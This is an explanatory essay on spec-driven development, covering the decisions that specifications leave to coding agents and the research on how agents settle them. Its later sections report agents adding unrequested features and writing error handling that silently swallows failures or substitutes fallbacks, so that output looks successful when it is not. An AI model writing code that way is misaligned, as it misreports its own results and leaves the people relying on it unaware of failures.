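# Implementation decisions that specifications leave to coding agents

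## What a specification leaves open

In spec-driven development, a person approves a written specification of what the software must do, and a coding agent then writes the code. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it finishes a software task. Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* that the practice barely existed before 2025 and now spans more than 70,000 public repositories on GitHub.

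Specification-driven development arose in response to vibe coding, a looser practice in which a developer describes a result, runs whatever the model produces and then adjusts the prompt. As the conversation gets longer, the requirements scatter across dozens of messages, and nobody can easily check whether they are complete. A specification gathers them in one document that a person can read before any code exists.

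### From specification to code

Tools for spec-driven development divide the work in slightly different ways. Kiro separates requirements, design and tasks, while OpenSpec uses proposals, specifications, designs, tasks and archives. GitHub's Spec Kit goes from specification to plan, then tasks, then implementation, and each phase produces a text file that the next phase uses.

Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) describes what belongs in each file. The specification covers what the software should do and why, and deliberately excludes technical decisions. The plan covers the frameworks, libraries, databases and infrastructure the software will use. The task list breaks both into pieces that an agent can work through in phases. The agent drafts these files from a person's prompts, and the person reviews and corrects them and, once satisfied, tells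 the agent to build.

The person approves purposes and functions in the specification, technologies in the plan, and the division of work in the task list, but can approve only what those files contain. Claudino and colleagues point out that the templates that come with these tools show where information belongs but not how much is enough, and that a specification can fill every section and still leave assumptions unstated. One practitioner they interviewed described the agent as "making a decision even if I don't".

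### A specification in three lines

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers take their order history away with them, and a product manager approves this specification:

1. A signed-in customer can download their orders as a CSV file.
2. The file contains only that customer's own orders.
3. The customer starts the download from the orders page.

CSV stands for comma-separated values, a plain-text format for tables that spreadsheet programs can open. The three lines are short and consistent, and a tester could check each one. The agent still has to decide at least five things that none of them covers.

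| Kind of decision | What is open | One program that fits | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | The database query fails halfway | The customer receives the rows read so far | The customer receives an error message and no file |
| Retention | How long the file stays on the server | The server deletes it after the download | It stays until somebody removes it |
| Access | Who can open the file's link | Only the customer who asked for the file | Anyone who has the link |
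| Performance | How the program reads the orders | It loads all rows into memory and then writes the file | It streams them, reading and writing a few rows at a time |
| Dependency | Which package writes the CSV | The one that comes with the programming language | One from a public package registry |

A dependency is a package written by others that the software needs to build or run. Some of the five matters affect one another. A program that streams rows straight to the customer's browser may never store a file on the server, so the questions about retention and the link may not arise. If the query fails partway through, the program will already have sent some of the orders, which makes a clean error message harder to deliver. An agent that picks streaming for speed also partly decides three other rows of the table.

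### What counts as a silent decision

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026), a paper about a tool that lists such choices, calls a choice an "implicit assumption" if it meets three conditions: the text that the person wrote does not state it, the code behaves as if it held, and at least one alternative would have satisfied the same text while producing meaningfully different code. Such a choice is also a silent decision if nobody reports it to the person who approved the specification. If an agent ends its work with a note that download links expire after a day, that decision is not silent. Neither is the choice of a CSV package if the plan names the package and the product manager has read that part of the plan.

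The access row shows how the conditions work. None of the three lines mentions the link, and the code must either check who is opening it or not check. Read literally, the text allows a link that works for anybody, because line 1 gives signed-in customers an ability without denying it to anyone else, and line 2 limits what is in the file but not who reads it. The product manager might well answer that "signed-in" obviously implied an access check, and many engineers would agree. The failure row is even harder to classify, because "their orders" could mean all of their orders, in which case half a file violates line 1 and the agent has made a mistake. The third condition thus depends on a judgement about what the words allow, and reasonable readers will sometimes disagree about whether a case is a gap or a violation.

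Silent decisions turn up in tiny programs too. Wu takes an exercise of the kind that job interviewers set for programmers: the prompt supplies some whole numbers and a desired sum, and asks for two of the numbers that make that sum. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered with seven lines of code containing four choices that the prompt had not made:

- The function returns the positions of the two numbers in the list, where it could have returned the numbers themselves.
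- It stops at the first pair and does not look for others.
- It returns an empty list when no pair exists, where it could have raised an error.
- It builds a lookup table, spending memory to save time.

To make "meaningfully different" testable, Wu requires two programs to show different observable behaviour on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude. This test works well for the choice between returning an empty list and raising an error, because the programs behave differently when a list has no matching pair. It works less well for the choice between using a lookup table and trying every pair. When the list contains exactly one matching pair, both programs return the same answer and differ only in time and memory.

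Wu's example raises a similar difficulty. A login system stores scrambled passwords, and the agent may scramble them with MD5, an old and weak method, or with bcrypt, which is much safer. Wu counts the choice as meaningful because the two methods produce different strings for any password. Yet a customer logging in would notice no difference, since both versions accept the right password and reject the wrong one. The choice matters when a thief copies the database and tries to guess the passwords. "Behaves differently" therefore has to include running time, memory use, what remains on disk and what an outsider can reach. Under this broader definition, every row of the table qualifies, even a choice between two CSV packages that write identical files, because the packages have different maintainers and flaws.

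The wider reading also admits many trivial decisions. The choice between "orders.csv" and "order-history.csv" as the file's name meets all three conditions, but hardly any product manager would want to hear about it. Variable names inside the code do not qualify, since changing them does not change the program's behaviour. A decision is consequential when its alternative would change behaviour, cost, risk or legal position in a way that the approver would care about. Wu leaves consequence out of the definition and instead records a severity for each assumption. That seems right, because nobody can tell from the code alone which decisions are consequential. The date format in the file is a serious matter if the customer's accounting program rejects it, but only a matter of taste if the customer just wants to look at the file. The agent has to estimate what the approver would care about, and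 for a silent decision it does so without having heard from the approver on the point.

### Omission and ambiguity

Wu's first condition covers the defects of ambiguity, where a text can be read in more than one way, and omission, where it leaves the matter out.

Microsoft gives an example of ambiguity in which members of a team building a notification system each interpret "notification preferences" differently. The product manager takes it to mean a separate switch for each channel, the server engineer builds one switch for everything, and the interface engineer expects a connection to the user's operating system settings. The designer's drawings would require the team to rebuild half of the service that handles users. All of their assumptions are reasonable. The phrase "their orders" in the shop's specification is ambiguous in the same way. If a customer on a company account has placed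 ten orders and colleagues have placed ninety, the phrase could mean the ten or the full hundred. The query that fails halfway is an omission rather than an ambiguity, because nothing in the specification covers it.

Requirements engineers have long distinguished ambiguity from incompleteness. The international standard for software requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148:2018, lists "unambiguous" and "complete" as separate qualities. Claudino and colleagues based a ten-quality scale partly on that standard and used it to score 114 open-source repositories, giving each quality 0 to 3 points. They found that a repository could be exemplary on one of these two qualities but not the other, so they picked model repositories separately for each quality.

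Ambiguities and omissions in a specification need different repairs. A second reader can see an ambiguous phrase and question it. A colleague asked for a "fast" query will probably want to know how fast, under what load and how anyone will check. Claudino and colleagues interviewed a practitioner whose team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Careful rewording fixes problems like these. An omission leaves no phrase to question, so finding it takes some knowledge of how features of this kind go wrong. Removing every ambiguity from the shop's three lines would still leave all five rows of the table open.

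### Why some gap always remains

Many programs can satisfy the same specification, and the implementer delivers one of them. If a specification leaves *k* independent points open with two options each, it allows at least 2<sup>*k*</sup> programs that differ in ways somebody might notice. The five rows of the table give 32 programs, or somewhat fewer once dependencies between rows rule out some combinations. By approving the specification, the product manager approved all of them.

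Adding a line to a specification reduces the set of programs that satisfy it. "Only the customer who requested the file can open its link" rules out half of the possible combinations of choices, but it also raises a new question about what the program should do when a stranger tries the link. It could show an error, show the login page, or respond as if the file did not exist. A specification that only one program could satisfy would have to settle everything that the code settles, so writing it would amount to programming.

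Even a mathematically exact specification can leave the choice of method open. Panchekha proves a Fibonacci function correct against its specification, then lists seven ways of computing the same numbers, from plain recursion through a loop with two variables to methods based on matrices and number fields. All seven satisfy the specification of the function as a whole, so the proof guarantees the right number but doesn't establish which method the program uses. Plain recursion repeats so much work that it is impractically slow for large inputs that the loop handles quickly. Someone who cares about the method needs a further specification that describes the inside of the function.

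Microsoft presents this freedom as an advantage of keeping specifications separate from code. For example, a team can have an agent build the same component in Rust and Go from one specification and compare their speed. Microsoft also suggests that people writing a plan consider how much the choice of a particular library matters before deciding whether to leave it to the agent. Someone who decides it matters little delegates the choice knowingly, while the product manager who never thought about a query failing halfway has left the agent to decide how to handle that failure without realizing it.

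Closing the consequential gaps in a specification before work starts is tedious, and an old argument holds that it is also impossible in principle. *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* (Swartout and Balzer, 1982) gives two reasons against the view, held by some colleagues, that the specification should be finished before implementation begins. First, the available technology may force a change in the specification. A programmer who implements a stack (a pile of items in which the last one in is the first one out) as an array of fixed size may impose a maximum depth that the specification never had. Second, an implementation choice may suggest additions. If a programmer builds an editor's search command on an existing pattern-matching routine that supports wild cards, wild cards may become part of what the editor is meant to do. The paper works through both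 points using the controller of a machine that routes packages.

Both things could easily happen to the shop. If its hosting service cuts off any request that runs longer than thirty seconds, customers with long histories cannot download them directly. The program has to prepare the file in the background and store it. Someone then has to decide how long to keep it, which was not a question when the product manager approved the specification. If the CSV package can also write Excel files, somebody will probably want an Excel button. Swartout and Balzer argued from examples and measured nothing, so their paper does not establish how often implementation reshapes a specification. But a few convincing cases are enough to show that some decisions become visible only to whoever is writing the code. In 1982 a programmer could walk down the corridor and mention the limit on the stack, but in spec-driven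 development an agent writes the code after the specification has been approved.

A fuller specification may still help. In the repositories that Claudino and colleagues scored, the top third for specification quality spent 11.8% of their commits (saved sets of changes) on fixing bugs, against 20.4% in the bottom third. The comparison is observational, and the groups also differed in size, with a median of 12.5 contributors per repository in the top third and 3 in the bottom third. Results for the density of bugs and vulnerabilities were mixed, and the researchers treat the associations as a source of hypotheses. The score also combines ten qualities, so the figures don't isolate any effect of having fewer omissions.

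### Freedom to choose and the duty to document

Programming language designers have left deliberate gaps in specifications for decades. The C standard, for example, leaves many decisions to the people who write compilers, the programs that turn C code into something a machine can run. The draft by ISO/IEC (2020) calls behaviour "unspecified" when the standard provides two or more possibilities and imposes no further requirement on which one the compiler uses. An example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments. Behaviour is "implementation-defined" when it is unspecified and "each implementation documents how the choice is made", as with what happens to the highest bit when a program shifts a signed integer to the right.

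The compiler writer is free to choose in both cases, and the only difference is that implementation-defined choices must be documented. The standard requires a conforming compiler to come with a document that defines all its implementation-defined characteristics. The manual of GCC, a widely used C compiler, has a chapter that covers them by area, with references to the sections of four editions of the standard. The chapter also notes where a choice follows from the conventions of the platform that the program will run on.

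In these terms, a silent decision is unspecified behaviour, and an agent that reported its choices would turn it into implementation-defined behaviour without giving up any freedom. The comparison is limited, though, because C also has "undefined" behaviour, which includes anything the ISO/IEC standard doesn't explicitly define and on which it imposes no requirements. Under that rule, the shop's program could do anything when its query fails halfway, including deleting the orders. But people who approve three lines of English rely on unwritten good sense to rule out the worst programs, and they expect the agent to share it.

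C programmers can also protect themselves from the compiler's choices by writing what the standard calls a strictly conforming program, whose output does not depend on any unspecified, undefined or implementation-defined behaviour. The product manager lacks this protection because the shop has only one export feature and must accept whatever it does. GCC's maintainers know what they have to document because the standard marks each implementation-defined behaviour and summarises them in an annex. The shop's specification has no such annex, so somebody or something would have to recognise that the agent had made a choice before the agent could document it.

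## How a coding agent fills the gaps

On each turn of its loop, a coding agent sends a language model one long text containing the specification, the project files opened so far, any standing rules from the team, and instructions from the company that makes the agent. The model replies with more text or a command to run, and the agent adds the result and sends everything again. If the specification doesn't cover a failed database query, the model still has to write something at that point in the program. It follows cues in the rest of the text and, where there are none, patterns it learned in training.

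Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and named five mechanisms by which agents settle the structure of a system without anyone reviewing the choice:

- Model selection: different language models write structurally different code, so switching models can change the design.
- Task decomposition: the way an agent divides up its work tends to become the division of the program into modules.
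- Default configuration: if the team sets no rules, the agent falls back on its training.
- Scaffolding and autonomous generation: a starter template already contains a framework, a database and a login system, and an agent that builds a whole project from one prompt picks all of these at once.
- Integration protocols: the tool determines how the finished system connects to outside services, either through a shared standard or through connections specific to that tool.

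The survey identifies places where choices can arise but does not measure how often they do. It also leaves out a project's existing code, which had a very strong influence in later experiments.

### Habits from training

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, asked four agents to add one endpoint (an address where a program answers requests) to a small task-management program in Python. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol. The researchers studied six small choices, each with two acceptable options, either of which the hidden tests allowed. One was whether to return a task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1". Another was whether to report a missing record on the spot or pass the error to a central handler.

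Zhu and colleagues first removed every existing endpoint, so the agents had no example to copy. In 359 of 360 runs, the agent picked the option that all four agents favoured. The agents returned numbers as numbers, used the shorter names and handled errors where they occurred. The researchers point out that each of these defaults is the most direct way to write the required behaviour, while each alternative adds a conversion, a wrapper or some other step that the task gives no reason for.

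The direct way is usually fine, but the reason for doing something else is often missing from the task description. For example, a company might need text identifiers because a partner's software corrupts very large numbers, and an agent given only the request for one endpoint would not have that information.

Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, looked at larger choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a task-management service six times, three from only a list of functions and three from the list plus a prose description of the intended architecture. The description called for separate services that each own their data and communicate only by publishing events. Without the description, the agent put simple request handlers around one shared data store every time. These three versions worked and covered every required route. Another instance of Sonnet 4.6 graded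 the code, giving an average of 5.08 out of 10 without the description and 8.42 with it.

That gap exaggerates how bad the unguided code was. The overall grade averages four marks, two of which measure how well the code fits an architecture that the unguided agents never saw. Those two marks account for nearly three quarters of the difference. The mark for code quality fell less, from 9.00 to 7.33. With only three trials on each side, the comparison is good evidence that this model prefers a flat structure for a small service, but weaker evidence that the preference is a mistake.

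### The code already in the project

Agents mostly extend existing software, so Zhu and colleagues restored the endpoints, three for tasks and three for projects, and rewrote them all in the style the agents had avoided. The agents now followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs, by coincidence the same count as before. But the request included an instruction to follow the project's conventions, as contribution guidelines often do.

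The location of existing examples mattered more than their number. The new endpoint belonged with the tasks, and when the three task files used one style and the three project files used the other, the agents adopted the task files' style in about 96% of runs. They had not overlooked the project files. In all 45 runs where Sonnet had to choose an identifier format and some project files differed from the task files, it had the project files in its context, and it discussed the conflict in 22 of those runs. Which task file contained an example could also matter. In a test of naming style, Sonnet followed a single example in 11 of 15 runs when it was in the file that lists tasks, but never followed two examples in the other two task files. The researchers could not explain why that file had so much influence.

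They found the same preference for nearby code in four open-source projects. All 945 working implementations whose error handling they could classify followed the nearby code.

Copying an earlier decision goes wrong when the reason for it no longer applies or was never good. Suppose the shop already lets customers download invoices through links that anyone can open, because somebody built that feature in a hurry. An agent adding the order export could copy those public links. Zhu and colleagues tested naming, data formats and code structure, so their results do not show how strongly an agent would copy a weak access rule.

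Old code can also serve as the specification. Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, move 12 features of a shopping-mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C#. Working from the old source code and written conventions, the agent completed each feature in one session without human feedback. Alves, who maintains the system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the old code. The new code preserved 70% of them overall, with 92% preserved in the simplest features and 47% in the most complex. The researchers classed 94 of the 100 failures as omissions and six as bad implementations.

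The agent mostly kept explicit rules, such as a check inside a clearly named class, but tended to lose implicit ones, which sat in optional parameters, in settings loaded at startup or in the code behind a form. For example, the old program loaded only brands with an identifier above zero to keep invalid records out of the list, and the agent dropped that condition. It also dropped part of an approval process. The old program could email the people who had to approve a purchase request and hold the request until they acted, but the new one saved every request as open and emailed nobody.

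A feature with 4,158 lines kept 92% of its business rules because they were in well-organised classes, while one with 926 lines kept 67%, so size alone does not explain the losses. A second engineer reviewed the 160 business rules and agreed with Alves on 149. Still, the case covers one system with one run per feature, and the researchers gave examples of explicit and implicit rules without counting each kind. The case is consistent with the findings of Zhu and colleagues if agents easily pick up a pattern repeated in several nearby files but often miss a condition that appears once in an unexpected place.

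### Standing rules and hidden instructions

An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains a project's standing rules for a coding agent. Zhu and colleagues wrote every existing endpoint in one style, then added a rule to this file to use the other style, with a statement that the rule took precedence. None of the 60 runs without the rule used the other style, and all 60 runs with it did. In the four open-source projects, a similar rule raised the count from 0 of 120 runs to 117 of 120.

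A written rule in the request succeeded in 59 of 60 runs, compared with 38 for a code example. Sonnet ignored the example in all 15 of its runs on identifiers. An example adds one more precedent to the several the agent already has, whereas a rule with a stated priority specifies which one to follow.

A written rule reliably settles a choice, but only if somebody anticipated that choice. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Paixão, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that developers give limited attention to security and performance in their instruction files. On those subjects, the agent can often rely only on the existing code and its training.

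An instruction can also change things it never mentions. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, Mehta (2026) had agents build the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification. The application was a shared board where a team posts and sorts comments about its recent work. In some runs, the instruction file contained one paragraph asking for a "premium, modern, and polished" look. The 45 Claude Code runs without any such request all scored 3 out of 5 for appearance, and the 18 runs with the paragraph averaged 4.7. With Opus 4.7, the agent also invented product names and built unrequested marketing-style landing pages. In one run, a decorative blur broke card dragging. At the highest effort setting Mehta used with Opus 4.7, all six runs without the paragraph worked the first time, but only one of the six with it did. These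 groups are small, and Mehta ran the one with the paragraph several weeks later.

The companies that make coding agents add their own instructions. Paixão and colleagues intercepted the first request that 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models. In one release of Claude Code, the user's words made up 0.03% of the request, though the prompt was a five-word placeholder and a real specification would take up a larger share. The companies revise these instructions from release to release, and some revisions change the rules about coding style. For the four open-source agents, the researchers found a direct explanation for only 48% of the changes they examined. They did not test how the changes affect the code that agents write, but a team that keeps its specification, model and instruction file fixed may still get different defaults after updating the agent.

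### Templates and the wording of the request

A template can determine some implementation decisions before the agent starts. The builders Bolt.new, Lovable and v0 all default to React (a library for building interfaces), TypeScript (a typed version of JavaScript) and Tailwind (a toolkit for styling pages). A person who asks for a to-do list with a login gets these technologies without having compared them with others. Konrad and colleagues note that a common set of tools makes knowledge easier to pass on but also exposes many products to the same flaws. Specification templates also influence the agent's choices, for instance when they include an instruction to guess missing details.

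To illustrate the effect of wording, Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts.

| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main parts of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | 141 | 2 | List loader and chat handler |
| Return structured data and check it against a schema | 472 | 4 | Schema, retry handler and fallback replies |
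| Search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass customers to a human | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, loop for calling tools and SQLite database |

Konrad and colleagues conclude that wording alone produces different systems for the same task. Their demonstration does not support this, because the prompts ask for different features, and a chatbot that looks up accounts needs more code than one that reads answers from a list. They present the demonstration as an illustration and acknowledge that the prompts set different expectations for the architecture. They also built each version only once, so chance may account for some of the difference.

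The table contains a few plausible silent decisions. The second prompt asked for a check on the data, but the agent also added retries for failed attempts and fallback replies. In the third program, the agent used SQLite, a small database that keeps its data in a file, although the prompt listed three other tools and did not mention it. All three programs used Express, a web framework, although none of the prompts, as the paper summarises them, named one. Konrad and colleagues want teams to review prompts as part of the architecture and record the choices that follow from them.

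Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, kept the features the same and varied the guidance. Claude Opus 4.8 implemented sixty successive change requests for one endpoint of a pet-clinic application. Some runs received only the change requests. Others also had a paragraph asking for well-structured code, an automatic quality check, the formula that scored the code's structure, or a second agent that reviewed each change. One version of the application used Spring, a Java framework in which a new rule usually becomes another statement in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, in which a new rule becomes a separate function that the developer connects to the rest. Ten runs for each combination of guidance and framework produced 6,000 implementations.

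The total complexity of the finished code varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure. In the Spring version, the code's arrangement varied much more. With no extra guidance, 34% of all changes fell in the most-changed file, compared with 12% with the scoring formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the figure was about 11% with no guidance. The paragraph, the quality check and the formula barely changed it, while the reviewing agent raised it to 15%. How far wording can steer an agent therefore depends partly on how many places the framework offers for new code.

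Sagenschneider works for OfficeFloor and chose the measures after the runs, but also reports results that count against the framework. The Spring version was cheaper and faster to change, and a fresh agent that read its code recovered slightly more of the rules. Guidance about structure also lowered the share of late checkpoints that passed every test written so far, from 30% in the Spring version without extra guidance to 16% with the paragraph about good structure and 3% with the formula. Nearly every new rule worked when the agent added it, but the additions broke earlier rules. Individual runs varied widely, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

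These percentages exclude two tests whose answers the specification did not determine. In one, a flag let a user save a pet owner who looked like a duplicate within the same household. The specification did not say whether the flag also applied when every identifying detail matched, so the agent had to decide.

### Work split among several agents

Some tools divide a job among several agents. Claude Code can hand individual files to sub-agents, and Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, can run several in parallel on separate copies of a project. One agent may then have no information about what another has just decided.

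In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested what happens when two agents make such decisions differently. Each agent wrote half the methods of a Python class, and a program pasted the halves together. Across 51 classes, the combined code passed 58% of the tests when the agents had full descriptions of the methods, and 25% when they had only the methods' names and inputs. A single agent that wrote the whole class passed 89% with full descriptions and 56% with only names and inputs. Typically, one half stored its records in a list while the other expected a dictionary, where a program looks up each record by a key. The class could therefore fail even if each half was correct on its own. The instruction "Publish positions" leaves this choice to each agent, while "add to the job_listings list" specifies a list.

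Chacón Sartori forced this clash by telling one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. Neither could see the class's setup code, which the single agent could see. In a follow-up, both agents saw the setup code, and results were still 16 percentage points worse when the work was split, but the opposing instructions remained in place. The experiment therefore measures the damage from incompatible choices but not how often agents make them. Zhu and colleagues' agents nearly always agreed on small choices when they had no examples to follow, so clashes may be less common without opposing instructions. But sub-agents may have read different files, and nearby files strongly influence their choices.

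Chacón Sartori also asked another agent to merge the two halves. The agent reached 89% with the full specification and 53% with only the names and inputs. Adding a list of detected conflicts to the names and inputs made no difference, since knowing that one half uses lists and the other dictionaries does not show which one the class needs.

### Different code from the same specification

In seven of Mehta's runs, Opus 4.6 worked from the same specification with the same settings. The resulting programs had 10 to 17 source files, 792 to 1,319 lines of code, and 41 to 626 lines of handwritten styling. Their functional scores were all between 38 and 42 out of 42.

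Counts of files and lines are only a rough guide to how many decisions differed, but the choice of database package had obvious consequences. The specification asked for storage in SQLite. Some runs used a package that had to be compiled, and it failed to build inside the container, the self-contained bundle in which the application was supposed to run. Runs that chose a database in WebAssembly, a portable format, avoided the problem. The container failed at the first attempt in 40 of the 90 runs, and this build failure was one of the recurring reasons.

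Upgrading the model changed which problems appeared. At the same effort setting, the container worked first time in 5 of 26 runs with Opus 4.6 and 18 of 24 with Opus 4.7. But the application failed to start on the developer's own machine more often with the newer model, in 10 of 24 runs compared with 1 of 26. The two models' average scores differed by less than a point.

Zhu and colleagues measured unstated choices more directly. When one of the three task files in a project returned identifiers as text and the other two returned numbers, Sonnet 4.6 chose text in 10 of 15 identical runs, while gpt-6-sol chose it in 1 of 15. The agents almost always made the same choice when the existing examples all agreed or when there were none, but their choices often varied when the examples were mixed, as they are in many older projects.

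If an agent picks one of two options with probability *q*, two independent runs make the same choice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For Sonnet's identifiers, this is 56%. Small uncertainties compound over several choices. Suppose the agent makes its usual choice on each of the five open points in the shop's specification 90% of the time, and the points are independent. Two runs then agree on any one point 82% of the time, but on all five only 37%. The 90% is an assumption, since nobody has measured these five choices.

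Developers used to be able to reduce variation by lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, but Mehta reports that Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any value except the default. Increasing Opus 4.7's reasoning effort did make the software more reliable, raising the share of runs that worked perfectly the first time from 28% to 89%. Mehta describes this as a reduction in variation, but the programs did not become more alike in every respect. In the runs without extra tools or design instructions, the amount of handwritten styling ranged from 273 to 395 lines at the lower reasoning effort and from 174 to 468 at the higher one.

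Stable scores have the same limitation, because two programs can earn the same grade and still differ in everything the tests leave out. For example, *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents repeatedly extend web applications, found that Anthropic's Fable 5 had the steadiest grades over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 against about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

The format of the specification has some effect on how similar the resulting code is. *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development* (2026) compared 840 implementations by two models. Structured requirements produced more similar code than Spec Kit or OpenSpec, by roughly one standard deviation. The similarity fell when the agent also had to cite the requirements in the code, which suggests that the measure is affected by wording as well as decisions. Some of the advantage may therefore be unrelated to the choices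 the specification leaves unstated.

These results matter for teams that plan to regenerate their code. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that the specification is the stable product, that reviewers should concentrate on it, and that the next model update may replace all of the code. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that gaps in a specification reappear in unpredictable forms when an agent regenerates the code. The experiments support this warning wherever the specification leaves a choice open and the agent has no clear precedent. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that explicit specifications, with an automatic check that rejects unsuitable code, make development reproducible across model versions, but the paper acknowledges that the check limits variation only in the properties that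 the specification expresses.

The shop's first export feature might delete each file after the download, and a regenerated version might keep the files indefinitely. Both satisfy all three lines of the specification. Only the old code recorded the decision to delete, so a team that clears the project before regenerating it removes an example the agent could have followed. Regenerating one feature and leaving the surrounding code in place is probably safer, at least if that code handles similar decisions well.

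A team can check how much its specification leaves open before throwing any code away. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a regeneration test in which an agent that has not seen the original change rebuilds it from the specification alone, starting from the same version of the project. A verifier then compares the rebuilt change with the original. Some differences will be mistakes, and the rest will be decisions that the specification does not contain.

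## Error handling and performance

Comparing two versions of the export would reveal choices that ordinary use does not. The shop's customers normally get the same file whether the program reports errors or hides them, and whether it needs 2 MB of memory or 400 MB. The difference appears only when the database fails or many large customers download at once.

### What a program can do when an operation fails

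In most modern programming languages, an operation that fails raises an exception. This signal stops the current function and passes to the function that called it, then to that function's caller, until it reaches a piece of code called a handler. If no handler catches it, the request or the whole program ends with an error. Whoever writes a function decides whether to catch exceptions there and what to do next. For the shop's database query, an agent has five common options:

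- Raise an error. The export stops and the customer sees a message that the download failed. Nobody receives wrong data, but one unreadable order can block a file of thousands.
- Return an empty value. The function hands back an empty list and the program carries on. This is correct for a search without matches, but after a failed query it tells customers that they have no orders.
- Retry. The program runs the query again, usually after a pause. Retrying gets past brief network faults, at the price of a longer wait and more work for a database that may already be overloaded. Repeating a read is harmless, while repeating a payment may charge the customer twice.
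- Substitute a fallback. The program takes the orders from somewhere else, such as last night's copy. The customer gets a file, but today's orders are missing from it.
- Log and continue. The program writes a line to its log, a record of events for developers, and goes on with whatever data it has. The customer never sees the log.

Programs often combine these, for instance by retrying twice and then raising an error. Combinations can have unintended side effects. If the export function makes three attempts and the database library it calls makes three attempts each time, one click can send nine queries.

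### How a failure becomes a plausible file

The following Python function collects a customer's orders for the export:

```python
def orders_for(customer_id):
    rows = []
    try:
        for row in db.query_orders(customer_id):
            rows.append(row)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("order query failed")
    return rows
```

Suppose a function is fetching a customer's 200 orders for a CSV export, and the database connection drops after 120. The query raises an exception, the handler logs it, and the function returns the 120 orders it has. Nothing in the list shows that it is incomplete, so the calling code writes it to the CSV file as usual. The customer, who may be using the file to prepare a tax return, has no reason to suspect that 80 orders are missing. If the connection fails at the start, the file is empty, just as it would be for a customer with no orders.

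The handler is also too broad, because `Exception` in Python covers almost every kind of error, including the programmer's own mistakes. If somebody later misspells a column name in the query, every customer will get an empty file, and the error will appear only in the log. Deleting the `try` and `except` lines would fix these problems, because the exception would then reach the part of the program that shows error messages.

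Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, calls the missing property "failure truthfulness", meaning that a program's output accurately reflects whether it succeeded or failed internally. In his example, a function saves data and returns the status "ok", but its error handler also returns "ok" when saving fails.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a similar failure in a working system, where a summary function counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the function left them out and the audit printed "all invariants hold". In the same system, 67 checks ran empty code for months and passed every time, because the program looked for their code under the wrong field name.

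Fallbacks can mislead in the same way. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The Louvain method, which finds clusters in a network, is suitable for this. He writes that agents given such a task usually add a simpler fallback in case the method fails, such as grouping the page names alphabetically. Someone looking at the finished groups may then be unable to tell whether the Louvain method or the fallback produced them.

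### Error handling in agent-written code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with human code. They emptied certain functions in real projects, had an agent rewrite them from a description, and kept only the versions that passed the project's existing tests. An agent then attempted the same follow-up task twice, once starting from the original human code and once from the agent's version. Across four models and four benchmarks, the success rate was lower on agent code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

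Patel and colleagues then examined 405 cases in which only one of the two starting points led to a solution. They looked for three changes that the agent might have made when rewriting a function:

- adding or removing a check that makes the function stop early on some inputs
- silently replacing a missing or invalid input with a default, so that the function continues where the human version would have raised an error
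- raising, catching or passing on exceptions differently

When the agent had made one of these changes, the odds that only the human starting point succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). Standard measures of the rewritten functions' complexity and length did not predict this outcome. A language model labeled the changes, and a manual check confirmed 48 of 50 decisions about whether a change belonged to this group.

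The link to the actual failures is weaker. In 262 cases, the follow-up work succeeded only when it started from the human code, and the agent's function differed in substance from the original, in error handling or otherwise. The difference remained after the follow-up work in 85.9% of these cases, but the language model could trace the failing test to it in only 20.6%. The comparison may also favour human code, because the follow-up tests came from the real projects and may check for the particular errors that the human version raises. An agent's function could fail such a test even if its error handling was reasonable.

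Parris used a scanner that searches code for patterns that hide failures to compare 955 files from agents' contributions with 955 human-written files matched by language and size. The scanner found 0.435 high-severity patterns per file in the agents' code and 0.242 in the human code. It counted 263 exception-handling failures in the agents' files and 185 in the human files. Scattered fallbacks were about equally common, with 33 in the agents' files and 35 in the human files, while the agents' files had fewer unsupervised background tasks, with 80 compared to 96. These results give more support to the complaint that agents swallow exceptions than to the complaint that they rely on fallbacks.

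The scanner cannot detect whether a developer wanted an error ignored, and Parris devised both the checks and the severity ratings. In his smaller pilot, with 300 files on each side, the two groups were nearly equal in Python. He suggests that training causes the habit because people who rate a model's output penalize a crash more than a wrong or incomplete result, so the model learns to avoid crashes. Nobody has tested this by comparing the same model before and after such training, which Parris names as a next step.

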